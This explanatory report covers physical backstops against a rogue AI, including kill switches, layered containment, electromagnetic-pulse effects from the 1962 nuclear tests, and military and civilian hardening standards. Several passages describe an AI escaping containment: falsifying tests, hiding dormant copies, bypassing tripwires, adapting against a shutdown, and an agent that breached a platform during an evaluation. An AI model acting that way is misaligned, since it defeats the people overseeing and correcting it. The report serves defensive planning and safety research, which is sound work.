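# Electromagnetic-pulse hardening and layered containment as backstops against advanced AI

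## What hardening, containment and backstops are

A backstop is a last measure meant to limit harm after earlier safeguards have failed. Developers of advanced AI work mostly on the earlier safeguards. They train a model to behave well, test it before release, monitor it in use and set company rules about which powers it may have. A smaller group of researchers and officials has asked what would be left if these failed, and many of their answers are physical. An operator could cut a data centre's power or its network cables. A government could protect the electricity grid so that an AI attack on it would do less damage. In the most drastic proposal, a state would detonate nuclear weapons above the atmosphere to try to destroy the computers running the AI with an electromagnetic pulse (EMP). An EMP is a short burst of electromagnetic energy that induces voltages in conductors and can upset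 or damage electronics.

People consider physical measures because AI systems need machines to run on, and the largest collections of machines are hard to hide. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that data centres for the most advanced AI draw hundreds of megawatts at fixed sites with known addresses. The Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, houses the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. The argument is weaker for smaller systems and for copies that have escaped. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point pointed out that AI already runs on phones, laptops and company networks: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

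### Where a backstop sits

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the handling of an AI emergency into four steps, much as computer-security teams do: detect the problem, verify it, respond, and recover. He finds that the literature deals almost exclusively with prevention, which comes before all four. A backstop belongs to the response step, since it neither makes an emergency less likely nor repairs the damage afterwards.

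The boundary between a backstop and recovery is not obvious. Gruetzemacher splits the response into containment, which stops the incident, and what he calls threat neutralisation, which removes the threat itself. If operators restore power after containment but before neutralisation, they recreate the conditions in which the incident began, and dormant copies of the AI may remain on other devices. A backstop therefore has to hold until neutralisation is complete. That may take a short time if someone only has to disable a faulty link between systems, and a very long time if an AI resists eradication.

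Prevention and backstop can also share a weak point. An automatic power cut is a backstop, but if it waits for an alarm from the monitoring system, it fails whenever the monitoring does. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and writes that the response should work even when both work badly. That is hard to achieve, because someone or something still has to decide to trigger the response.

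California Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed a similar sequence of responses, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan. A developer would have to contain a fault as soon as it found one. The state would step in only if the danger were grave and the developer could not or would not act, and a total shutdown would be the last resort.

### What counts as losing control

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, defines a "loss-of-control event" as a case in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend. A rogue AI is the system responsible for such an event. The definition doesn't require malice, so it covers a system that follows a badly specified goal as well as one that seeks power.

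Other definitions of loss of control use different criteria. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the risk is that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, collected such definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found them too varied to combine into one. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), existing work often leaves "control" itself undefined, and people could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

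If an AI agent broke out of a test and its developer stopped it a few days later, Vermeer's definition of loss of control would cover the case, but the stricter one in the international report would not. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The international report had concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the strict sense. The breach does not by itself contradict that conclusion, but it appears to fit the wider definition, which is more useful for assessing whether barriers hold.

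Gruetzemacher quotes a fuller wording of the strict definition from the same report, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and builds his framework on that difference. If regaining control is impossible, only preparation made beforehand could have helped. If it is "extremely costly", a backstop may still work, but somebody has to judge whether using it is worthwhile. The EU's wording also covers a case that the other two miss, in which a developer cannot rely on the off switch even though the model has not yet done anything wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that people might release a highly autonomous system on purpose. A switch controlled by the developer may then be of no use.

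### Three ideas behind "EMP and AI"

Nuclear weapons are the best-known source of a pulse, but *Electromagnetic Pulse*, an overview from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also lists specialised conventional munitions and directed-energy devices. A pulse can affect an area as small as a single locality or as large as a continent. CISA worries most about pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions (HEMP), which may disable large sections of the electricity grid.

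MITRE's *Electromagnetic Radiation Hardening*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, defines hardening as design measures that make electronics less susceptible to damage or disruption from electromagnetic threats. Engineers put the equipment inside conductive enclosures, which reflect or absorb the incoming field, and fit surge protectors where cables enter. No single measure protects completely, so they add protection to the building, the cabinet, the circuit board and the component. MITRE adds that claims about shielding need to be backed by standardised tests, and that a later repair or refitted connector can open a gap in a shield that previously passed.

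People who bring up EMP and AI together may have any of three projects in mind, and the projects have different purposes.

The owner of the expensive hardware that an AI runs on may want to harden it against enemy attack. CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, an opinion piece written after attacks on data centres in the Gulf in early 2026, predicts that operators will move AI data centres underground, power them with small on-site reactors and keep satellite links in case someone cuts the cables. Shielding the hardware against an electromagnetic pulse would make cooling harder. MITRE warns that sealed enclosures restrict airflow, and Help Net Security estimates that a single AI rack consumes 30 to 250 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat.

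A government may instead want to harden the infrastructure that people depend on, such as power, water, communications and transport. This protection is worth having against an enemy's electromagnetic pulse even if AI is never involved. Hardening against an AI has to include securing software as well as shielding equipment, since an AI could attack a power station through its control systems. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts this approach with older plans to confine an AI at its source. With hardening, the defender accepts that the AI may get out and tries to stop it when it does harm. If hardening worked, it would also work against an AI that obeyed a criminal or a hostile state, whereas confinement at the source would not.

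The remaining approach is to attack the AI's hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer calls this a possible last resort and considers its effectiveness highly uncertain.

Hardening an AI's hardware can defeat an electromagnetic pulse used to stop it, because shielding blocks a pulse regardless of who sends it. Even ordinary buildings provide some shielding. Vermeer estimates 20 decibels, a tenfold cut in field strength, for a windowless building with metal siding, and he suspects that large computing facilities offer significant shielding too. A data centre with its own reactor might also keep running after a pulse had brought down the grid.

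Hardening the infrastructure that people depend on has a more mixed effect. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will authorise a drastic shutdown more readily if they expect society to survive it. But Vermeer thinks a pulse might stop an AI by damaging the power grid, even if the AI's computers survived, and hardening the grid would prevent this for every data centre connected to it.

### Containment in layers

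*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses "containment" for the barriers that stop an AI under test from falsifying the tests, gaining resources, hiding dormant copies in firmware or breaking into computers on the internet. Gruetzemacher uses it for the steps that stop an incident already under way by targeting the data centres, networks and power that the AI needs. The word has to cover both keeping an AI system from reaching networks, machines or people beyond those its operators gave it and stopping its spread after an escape. Evidence about one does not carry over to the other, so a laboratory with a perfect record of keeping systems in has not learned from it how to stop one that escapes.

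Babcock and colleagues proposed containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers looked for more robust kinds of safety, not as a permanent answer. They cited doubters, including Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and they found some support for those doubts in the available software. Every major product for sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment that limits what it can reach, had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Nor did they think an air gap, the physical disconnection of a machine from the internet, was enough by itself, since a disconnected AI might still tamper with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. They therefore recommended "multiple dissimilar containment mechanisms", combined so that a flaw in any one would not expose the whole system.

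Safety engineers use "layers" to mean barriers in series, so that if one fails, the next is still in place. Redundancy means having several safeguards of the same kind, and diversity means having safeguards of different kinds. Two identical smoke alarms on the same mains circuit provide redundancy, because if one sensor wears out, the other alarm still sounds. But if a fire burns through the circuit before either alarm detects it, neither will sound. Replacing one of them with a battery-powered heat detector adds diversity, so that no single broken wire or bad batch of sensors disables both.

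Nuclear plants use both. The European Nuclear Society's *Diversity* describes installing multiple safety devices that also work on physically or technically different principles. Electropedia (2014), the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, presents diversity specifically as a defence against common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) notes that such failures are rare but can significantly reduce the availability of a plant's safety systems. The wider principle is "defence in depth", which requires the levels to be independently effective, according to a text quoted in slides for the Nuclear Safety Standards Committee (2016). AI containment looks vulnerable on independence. Two barriers multiply each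 other's protection only if they fail independently, and two pieces of security software may well share an operating system, a cloud provider or an administrator's password.

### Two ways to fail

A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire has failed on demand. One that shrieks over burnt toast has made a false trip.

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safeguard does not act when somebody needs it. The simple estimate divides failures by demands, so an emergency power cut that failed twice in 100 realistic trials would have a probability of about 2%. If a safeguard has never failed, its trials can still give an upper limit. If the true probability of failure is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. Thirty successes in a row are therefore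 consistent with a safeguard that fails almost one time in ten, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to one in a hundred. Several of the more dramatic proposals have had no trials, so they have no such limit. Vermeer thinks the effects of a pulse on real equipment are probably unknowable unless somebody sets one off. Shutdown procedures are easier to rehearse, and under the Californian plan independent bodies would test them regularly.

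False trips get less attention in writing about AI, although the harm they do grows quickly with the size of the measure. Restarting one server by mistake is a nuisance. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a widely used model could disrupt business operations overnight, and that triggering a kill switch too aggressively could do economic harm. Firing a pulse at a rogue AI that turned out not to exist would itself be a catastrophe. False trips can also cause failures on demand, because people may disable a safeguard that trips too often, as they do when they take the battery out of a smoke alarm.

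Designers can usually reduce missed emergencies by accepting more needless shutdowns, or false trips, and vice versa. If either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, the system misses fewer real emergencies but has more false trips. Requiring both sensors to trigger has the opposite effect. A fail-safe device accepts more false trips by design, because it goes to its safe state when it breaks as well as when it is triggered. This suits a test server, which can safely be off, much better than a power grid, which hospitals depend on. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Until those points are settled, nobody can say which shutdowns would count as false trips.

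### What kind of opponent

The estimate from trials assumes that real demands resemble the tests. A fire does not adapt to get around an alarm, but an AI might. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. An accidental loss of control ends once someone breaks the connections between the systems involved. In an adversarial one, the AI adapts and works against the response. Babcock and colleagues had the adversarial case in mind when they warned that an AI might bypass or remove its tripwires, the automatic checks that shut a system down when it behaves dangerously. In that case, 300 successful trials of an off switch show only that the switch works when nothing interferes with it.

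Each of these measures should be judged on whether anyone has shown that it works, how often it works, and against what kind of opponent. The literature treats the parts separately. MITRE and CISA deal with pulses and equipment and don't discuss rogue AI. Vermeer considers measures with global reach and deliberately leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to data centres. Babcock and colleagues wrote about containers for laboratory tests, and Gruetzemacher starts after control has been lost. Much of the hard evidence comes from older fields, where engineers defended against weapons, accidents and their own mistakes.

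## The high-altitude nuclear tests of 1962

Almost all public evidence of how a high-altitude nuclear pulse affects ordinary equipment comes from a few tests in 1962, which the United States held over the Pacific and the Soviet Union held over Kazakhstan. A 1963 treaty banned further explosions of this kind, and no one has measured a real pulse since, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms*. Anyone predicting what a pulse would do to the computers running an AI has to start from these tests and fill the gaps with calculation and simulation.

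### How a burst in space makes a pulse

A nuclear weapon gives off a burst of gamma rays, a very energetic form of radiation. Near the ground, the air absorbs them within a short distance. In space they travel freely until they reach the atmosphere, where most stop roughly 20 to 40 km above the ground, over an area that can span a continent. *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects* explains that a surface explosion therefore produces the strongest fields close by, but a high one produces troublesome fields over a much larger area. *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010) covers bursts above about 30 km.

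When a gamma ray hits an air molecule, it knocks out an electron, which travels onward at close to the speed of light. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electron's path, causing it to emit radio waves. The gamma rays, electrons and radio waves all move downwards at or near the speed of light, so the waves from successive layers of air reach the ground almost together and add up to one steep pulse. This first phase, called E1, lasts between a nanosecond and a microsecond, according to *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US government's National Coordinating Center for Communications. Cables, power lines and even circuit-board tracks act as antennas for the pulse.

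E2 follows, from about a microsecond to a second after the burst. It comes from gamma rays that have scattered in the air and gamma rays produced by the weapon's neutrons. E2 resembles the pulse from a lightning strike and is usually weaker, so existing lightning protection may be enough. But Luzetsky (2025), in *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*, points out that E1 may already have damaged that protection by the time E2 arrives.

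E3 lasts for minutes and has two causes. For about the first ten seconds, the expanding fireball pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside. Then, until about 300 seconds after the detonation, debris from the bomb heats and ionises a patch of the upper atmosphere. As the patch rises across the magnetic field lines, currents flow in it and disturb the magnetic field on the ground below. Both effects drive slowly varying currents through long conductors, much as a solar storm does. E3 is too weak to harm a laptop directly, but the small voltage in each kilometre of a power line adds up over hundreds of kilometres.

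### How strong, and how far

The usual benchmark for the peak of E1 is 50,000 volts per metre. Multiplying the field by the length of a conductor gives a simple estimate of the voltage, about 500 volts for one centimetre. A modern processor runs on about one volt. The estimate assumes an exposed conductor that lies along the field, so it overstates the voltage inside most equipment, where walls and the metal case weaken the field. A conductor that short also collects very little energy. The estimate fails for long wires because the pulse is over before it has travelled the length of the wire.

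A larger bomb does not raise the peak indefinitely. The electrons that the gamma rays knock loose free many more electrons in turn, and the air begins to conduct electricity and short-circuits the field. If *J* is the density of the current that the first electrons carry and *σ* is the conductivity of the air, the field levels off near

*E* ≈ *J*/*σ*

More gamma rays increase *J* and *σ* in about the same proportion, so their ratio hardly changes.

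The strength of the E1 pulse also depends on the weapon's design. In a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, gamma rays from the first stage ionise the air before the main burst arrives, which lowers the pulse's peak. The electrical engineer Emanuelson estimates in *Soviet Test 184*, a history of the Soviet tests, that a single-stage fission weapon with the same yield as the main Soviet device would have produced an E1 pulse three to five times stronger.

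E1 reaches as far as the horizon seen from the burst. With *r* for the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and *h* for the height of the burst, the radius of the affected circle, measured along the ground, is

*R* = *r* · arccos(*r* / (*r* + *h*))

with the angle in radians. A burst at 100 km gives a radius of about 1,120 km, and one at 400 km gives about 2,200 km. Four times the height only doubles the radius, because at these heights *R* is close to √(2*rh*).

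Maps of such circles can mislead, because the field varies greatly inside them. Electrons add to E1 only if the magnetic field turns them, which it does most sharply when they cross the field lines at right angles and not at all when they move along them. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope down towards the north, so the weakest spot lies somewhat north of the point beneath the burst and the strongest fields lie to the south. The pulse also weakens towards the horizon. The benchmark is the peak field at the worst-placed locations, and most of the circle would get less.

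### Starfish Prime

On the night of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll. The government wanted to know how such an explosion would affect its first satellites, and existing models were too crude to predict this, according to the American Physical Society. William Karzas and Richard Latter had estimated the fast pulse beforehand. But without an adequate theory, the instrument teams had trouble keeping the signal within their instruments' range, Mobility Engineering Tech reports.

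Honolulu was 1,445 km from the burst and well inside the circle. National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that radio stations were disrupted, an emergency siren went off and streetlights went out. Futurescience's *EMP History* puts the number of streetlights at about 300 and also reports that burglar alarms went off and a telephone company's microwave link was damaged.

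The streetlights have been studied most closely. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Vittitoe (1989) found that some 30 strings of lights had failed, about 1% of those in service. A severe storm typically took out about four strings. No bulbs broke. The failures came from a safety device, a small fuse made of two lead disks with a gap between them. It was supposed to spark over and bypass a string of lamps if the wire broke, but the pulse made it spark over when the wire was intact. A repair took about five minutes. The electricity company's distribution equipment, which had a lightning rating of 60,000 volts, was undamaged.

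Vittitoe rejected some people's suspicion that the flash, rather than the pulse, had put out the streetlights by triggering their photocells. His reasons were that the photocells had built-in delays of several seconds to several minutes and that an engineer watching from a hillside saw no lights go out. He then calculated what the pulse would have done to one circuit, on Ferdinand Street. He estimated the field at Honolulu at about 5,600 volts per metre, roughly a ninth of the benchmark, with a possible error of a factor of two. The wires ran within ten degrees of the pulse's direction of travel, so voltage built up along them to about 10,000 volts. After losses at the junctions, about 950 volts reached a fuse that sparked over at 1,000 to 1,200 volts.

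A result so close to the threshold would explain why a few strings failed and most did not. The result is fragile, though, because the conference version a year earlier, *Did high-altitude EMP [electromagnetic pulse] cause the Hawaiian streetlight incident*, gave voltages beyond the threshold, and Vittitoe did not claim that even the later analysis was rigorous. The 1% failure rate is also unreliable, because only some circuits had the vulnerable fuse and fewer still ran at the highest permitted voltage. Vittitoe speculated that perhaps 15% of the susceptible circuits had failed. The surviving repair records list 23 strings, but a foreman who had worked on them recalled many more.

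Seven satellites failed after the test, including Telstar, the first civilian communications satellite, according to heise's *Zahlen, bitte! How the USA destroyed its Telstar 1 satellite*. The pulse cannot have damaged Telstar, which went into orbit the next day, according to the short online history *Starfish Prime*. The explosion had left a belt of energetic particles in the Earth's magnetic field, and their radiation gradually damaged satellites that passed through it. Such a belt would affect the satellites of every country, including the one that fired the weapon.

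### The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union carried out three high-altitude tests of 300 kilotons each between 22 October and 1 November 1962. The first, Test 184, took place 290 km above an inhabited part of central Kazakhstan. Emanuelson thinks its E1 was not much more than 10,000 volts per metre anywhere in Kazakhstan. The damage was nevertheless more serious than in Hawaii, where the power lines were too short for E3 to have any reported effect.

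*Response of long lines to nuclear high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP)* (Greetsai, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 1998) examines an overhead telephone line about 500 km long that failed when its protective devices were damaged. Emanuelson, who gives the length as 570 km, reports that every surge protector on the line fired and every fuse blew. E1 drove an estimated 1,500 to 3,400 amperes through the line, but too briefly to melt a one-ampere fuse. E3 then drove about four amperes for long enough to melt all the fuses.

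A shielded power cable buried 90 cm underground also failed. Soil gives little protection from E3. The cable ran from Astana, now the capital, towards Almaty, and a fire broke out in a power station connected to it in the city of Karaganda. The magnetic field in the Karaganda region changed by 1,300 nanoteslas per minute, compared with 480 in the solar storm that blacked out Quebec in 1989. Emanuelson estimates that the Starfish Prime warhead, set off in the same place, would have more than doubled E1 and raised the magnetic disturbance to over 5,000 nanoteslas per minute. A higher yield may therefore increase the threat to power lines much more than the threat to small electronics.

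Emanuelson also lists damaged radios about 600 km from the burst, a radar knocked out at about 1,000 km, and broken insulators on power lines. Some military diesel generators failed a while after the explosions. The pulse had punctured the insulation of their windings at a weak point, and the generators' own voltage then burned through it. Similarly, in Honolulu, the lighting system's transformer supplied most of the heat that melted the lead in the fuses. Running equipment may therefore be at greater risk than equipment that is switched off and unplugged.

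The Soviet records ought to be better than the American ones, because scientists had placed instruments across the affected area and knew roughly what to expect. But Russia has released only a small part of them. Most foreign engineers first heard of the damage at a conference in Bordeaux in 1994. The figures for the current in the telephone line come from talks and do not appear in the published paper. Emanuelson could trace claims that the Karaganda power station was destroyed only to one sentence in the notes of a 1995 meeting. He also doubts that a single alternating-current cable could have run the reported 1,000 km. No information has come out about damage around the Baikonur launch site, where the fields were probably strongest. Emanuelson links a run of failed launches there to the tests, but calls this speculation.

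### From 1962 to modern electronics

The tests exposed working civilian networks to real pulses, with all three phases in sequence. They showed that a pulse can cause damage more than 1,000 km from the detonation. They provide almost no failure rates, because hardly anyone counted the exposed equipment that kept working. The fields at Honolulu and, by Emanuelson's estimate, across Kazakhstan were well below the benchmark of 50,000 volts per metre, so predicting effects at that level requires extrapolation.

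Electronics have also changed since 1962, when most radios and radars used vacuum tubes, which withstand a pulse well even if other parts of the same sets do not. In the *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2018 Report*, written for the US Air Force's Air University, Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio (2018) warn that most hardware now contains sensitive semiconductor electronics and that the people who ran the nuclear tests are retiring. Their concern about semiconductors is partly justified, since a voltage that a tube would tolerate can destroy a chip. Luzetsky also argues that modern systems remain vulnerable, but his historical examples are solar storms, such as those of 1921 and 1989. Solar storms produce no equivalent of E1, so they are evidence about power grids and long cables but provide little evidence about the chips in a server.

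However, much of today's equipment has protection that was rare in 1962. Designers build electronics to tolerate everyday interference, surge protectors are common, and optical fibre without metal parts picks up no current. Honolulu's lightning-rated power equipment was undamaged. Luzetsky objects that ordinary surge protectors react too slowly for E1 and that commercial interference filters cannot handle its power. The Honolulu evidence does not refute this objection, because the pulse there was weak and took about 38 nanoseconds to rise, compared with roughly 10 or less for the benchmark pulse. Only tests of modern equipment in simulated pulses can settle how chips would fare.

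The 1962 tests provide stronger evidence about long lines than about modern electronics. The effects of E3, the slow, late part of the pulse, depend mainly on the length and layout of the conductors, and the move from vacuum tubes to microchips has not changed that. If a state fired a pulse to stop an AI, it would have more reason, based on the tests, to expect problems in the grid that supplies a data centre than in the processors inside.

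## The US military standard for hardened facilities and tests of civilian equipment

The US military hardens some of its communications and missile sites against a high-altitude pulse, and much of its method is public. MIL-STD-188-125-1, the Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), sets the rules for fixed sites. (C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.) It covers sites that have to keep working during and after an attack, where even a computer restart may ruin the mission. An AI company that wanted its data centre to survive a pulse would probably start from the same design.

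### A metal box with few openings

Builders enclose the protected area in metal, including the floor and roof, with no gaps at the seams. The shield has to weaken incoming fields by 80 decibels, a factor of 10,000, at frequencies up to 1 GHz. The National Coordinating Center for Communications, whose 2019 guidelines adapt the military design for civilian use, recommends welded steel sheet 3 to 6 mm thick. Steel is strong and blocks low frequencies better than copper. Wire mesh shields less well and is hard to join to the pipes that pass through it.

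Any opening can leak, so designers keep openings few and bring pipes and cables in at one place, far from the doors. People enter through two doors with a metal vestibule between them, and an interlock can stop both doors from opening at once. A long metal corridor also works, because a metal tube blocks radio waves that are too long to fit across it. For a tube full of air and *d* metres wide, the waves it blocks are those below a frequency, in hertz, of about

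*f* = 1.5 × 10⁸ / *d*

The tube must also be at least five times as long as it is wide, so that the waves fade before they reach the far end. An air vent 10 cm wide blocks everything below 1.5 GHz, which is enough for E1, the fast first phase of the pulse. Portable electromagnetic weapons use frequencies up to about 10 GHz, and vents must be about 1 cm wide to block those. Designers pack many narrow tubes side by side to let in enough air.

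Cables are a harder problem because a power line collects energy along its whole length outside and carries the current through the wall, however thick the steel. Guidelines from the National Coordinating Center for Communications put the worst case for an overhead power line at about 300,000 volts, but another of their tables goes up to 5 million for long unshielded wires, so these figures are rough. A cable buried for the last stretch picks up less than a tenth as much. At the wall, engineers fit a surge arrester, which diverts high voltages to the ground, and a filter, which stops fast pulses but lets ordinary mains power through. For data, they prefer optical fibre without metal parts. If a box outside the shield converts signals from copper wire to fibre, the pulse will probably destroy it, so the box needs its own protection or must be something the site can do without.

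The site also needs hardened generators that can power the whole mission without the public grid. In one design, a motor outside turns a generator inside through a nonconductive shaft, so no metal power cables pass through the wall. Radio antennas and evaporative coolers do not work inside a steel box, so they are placed outside and protected separately.

The shield lets operators use ordinary equipment inside it. The Department of Defense sets no special requirements for computers there, and operators can replace them without hardening each new model. That would suit an AI company that often replaces its processors.

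### Testing and upkeep

Engineers test the protection during construction, when the building is finished, and once the equipment is installed and running. They place a transmitter on one side of the shield and a receiver on the other to measure how much of the signal gets through. They also inject strong current pulses into each cable outside and measure the current that arrives inside. For a metal conduit above ground that carries signal wires, the test pulse is 5,000 amperes, and no more than 0.1 ampere may reach the wires, a reduction by a factor of 50,000, or 94 decibels.

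The injected pulses have to be strong because some parts respond only above a threshold. A surge arrester does nothing until the voltage passes a certain level, and insulation may hold at 1,000 volts but break down at 10,000. A faint test signal is enough to measure the shielding of a steel wall, which weakens faint and powerful fields in the same proportion.

A site that passes its tests can fail later because steel corrodes, door seals wear, and a contractor may drill a hole for a new cable. Computers run equally well inside a leaky shield, so nobody notices the damage in daily use. The Department of Defense gives this as its reason for requiring maintenance over the life of the building. Engineers must retest the affected part of the shield whenever someone adds an opening or repairs a breach, and builders must install a permanent monitor that can detect leaks. A revised edition of the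 standard, the US military's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (2021), requires periodic retesting of the whole protection system.

Surge arresters can also fail without any sign. Some contain a gas that conducts when the voltage rises. After enough surges, the gas may stop responding, leaving the connected radio working but unprotected. Such faults last longer when tests are further apart. If a leak opens at a random time between yearly tests, the site will have been unprotected for six months on average when someone finds it.

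### The civil protection levels

Few civilian owners need the full military design. In version 2.2 of its guidelines (February 2019), the National Coordinating Center for Communications sets four levels of protection based on how long an outage the owner can accept. Each level adds to the one below it.

| Level | Outage accepted | Main measures | Shielding | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days | Lightning-rated surge protectors; spare equipment unplugged or wrapped in foil | None set | One week |
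| 2 | Hours | Surge protectors rated for a pulse; fibre or shielded cables; better battery supplies | None set | Protected from surges through the grid |
| 3 | Minutes | Shielded racks, rooms or buildings; tested parts; regular upkeep | 30 dB | 30 days |
| 4 | Seconds | Military construction and tests; two-door entrances | 80 dB | Over 30 days, plus another source |

The guidelines list data centres among the things to shield at Level 3. They reserve Level 4 mainly for presidential communications and strategic military missions, but suggest it may also suit life-support equipment and air traffic control. At both levels the shielding has to work up to 10 GHz, to protect against portable electromagnetic weapons as well as the nuclear pulse.

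To convert decibels into field strength, divide by ten for every 20 dB:

*E*(inside) = *E*(outside) × 10^(−dB/20)

Shielding of 20 dB reduces the benchmark field of 50,000 volts per metre to 5,000, 30 dB reduces it to about 1,580, and 80 dB reduces it to 5. Some Chinese and Russian authorities have claimed that special weapons could reach 100,000 or even 200,000 volts per metre. At 200,000, Level 3 shielding (30 dB) would leave about 6,300 volts per metre and Level 4 (80 dB) would leave 20.

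Many buildings already weaken the field. By the guidelines' rules of thumb, a wooden building provides no shielding, a windowless concrete one provides 10 dB and a windowless all-metal one provides 30 dB. An all-metal data hall might therefore meet the Level 3 figure without special work on its walls, but an unfiltered power cable would still carry the surge to the racks.

### What tests and models say about civilian equipment

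The National Coordinating Center for Communications combined laboratory tests of common equipment with a model of a burst 400 km above the middle of the United States, with a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. Equipment connected to an Ethernet cable needed a restart at 5 amperes and was damaged at 10. A landline telephone failed at 8,000 volts and a cordless telephone's power adapter at 4,000. The Center then used the model to calculate the share of US territory where the pulse would exceed these levels, assuming a 30-metre Ethernet cable or a one-kilometre telephone line.

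| Effect | No shielding | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network equipment damaged | 54.2% | 20.9% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Network equipment needs restart | 15.5% | 19.9% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Landline telephone damaged | 51.5% | 12.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Cordless telephone damaged | 78.0% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0% |

These are percentages of land area, not of devices. The model assumes that each cable runs directly away from the point beneath the burst, and the first column also assumes no shielding. Real cables run in all directions, mostly indoors, so the first column probably overstates the damage considerably. The steep drop from left to right is more informative because it suggests that modest shielding would prevent most failures of this kind.

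Ordinary electronics can also withstand brief pulses above their working voltages. Under international rules, manufacturers test commercial equipment with electrical pulses that rise in 5 nanoseconds and last about 50, close to the shape of the pulse that E1 produces on a cable. The pulses usually peak at 500 volts on data lines and 1,000 on power cords, and the equipment has to pass without restarting. Engineers expect up to 20,000 volts on indoor cables in an unshielded building, but perhaps only 4,000 at a less exposed site. A cheap surge protector can provide the eightfold reduction from 4,000 volts to 500. The most exposed site would need a 40-fold reduction.

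Luzetsky's argument that ordinary surge protectors react too slowly for E1 seems weaker for indoor power cords than for lines that come in from outside. The Center's engineers accept that a fast pulse can get past a protector at up to three times its rated voltage. For a 120-volt supply they recommend a protector rated at 240 volts, so the equipment might receive 720 volts, which is still below the 1,000 volts of the standard test. The 720 volts is a calculation, though, and the Center advises using protectors with published results from pulse tests.

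A pulse can also disable equipment without damaging it. In tests by the US EMP Commission, a body set up by Congress, some vehicles would not restart until someone disconnected the battery. If an AI cluster has thousands of processors working on one calculation, a few machines in that state could halt the job until someone found them in person. Small handheld devices are at little risk unless they have long antennas or cords attached, so copies of an AI on unplugged laptops and phones might survive a pulse even if the servers did not.

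None of the tests behind the Center's model involved AI accelerators, the specialised processors on which large models run. A surge from a cable would first reach an accelerator's power supply and network connection, which may resemble the equipment tested. But the failure of equipment such as a telephone adapter doesn't show how large a surge the accelerator itself could tolerate.

### The dispute over nuclear power stations

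Testing a router is much easier than testing a power station. *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0* (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2019) describes how a task force at the US Air Force's Air University debated this point with staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The report includes the staff's comments in an appendix.

The NRC staff expect reactors to shut down safely after a pulse. They rely on a 1983 study by Sandia National Laboratories and another in 2009, which combined limited physical tests with computer models. They also point to steel-reinforced concrete walls several feet thick, emergency generators that stay disconnected until needed, and shutdown controls that go to a safe state when they lose power.

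Stuckenberg and colleagues reply that nobody has tested a complete plant. They say tests on real equipment have shown models to be wrong by orders of magnitude. They note that the Air Force hardens its missile silos even though many lie under tens of feet of concrete. They add that a generator that survived the first pulse while disconnected could fail in a second pulse after starting up. They also worry that the digital controls replacing analogue ones in plants may fail above 8,000 volts per metre.

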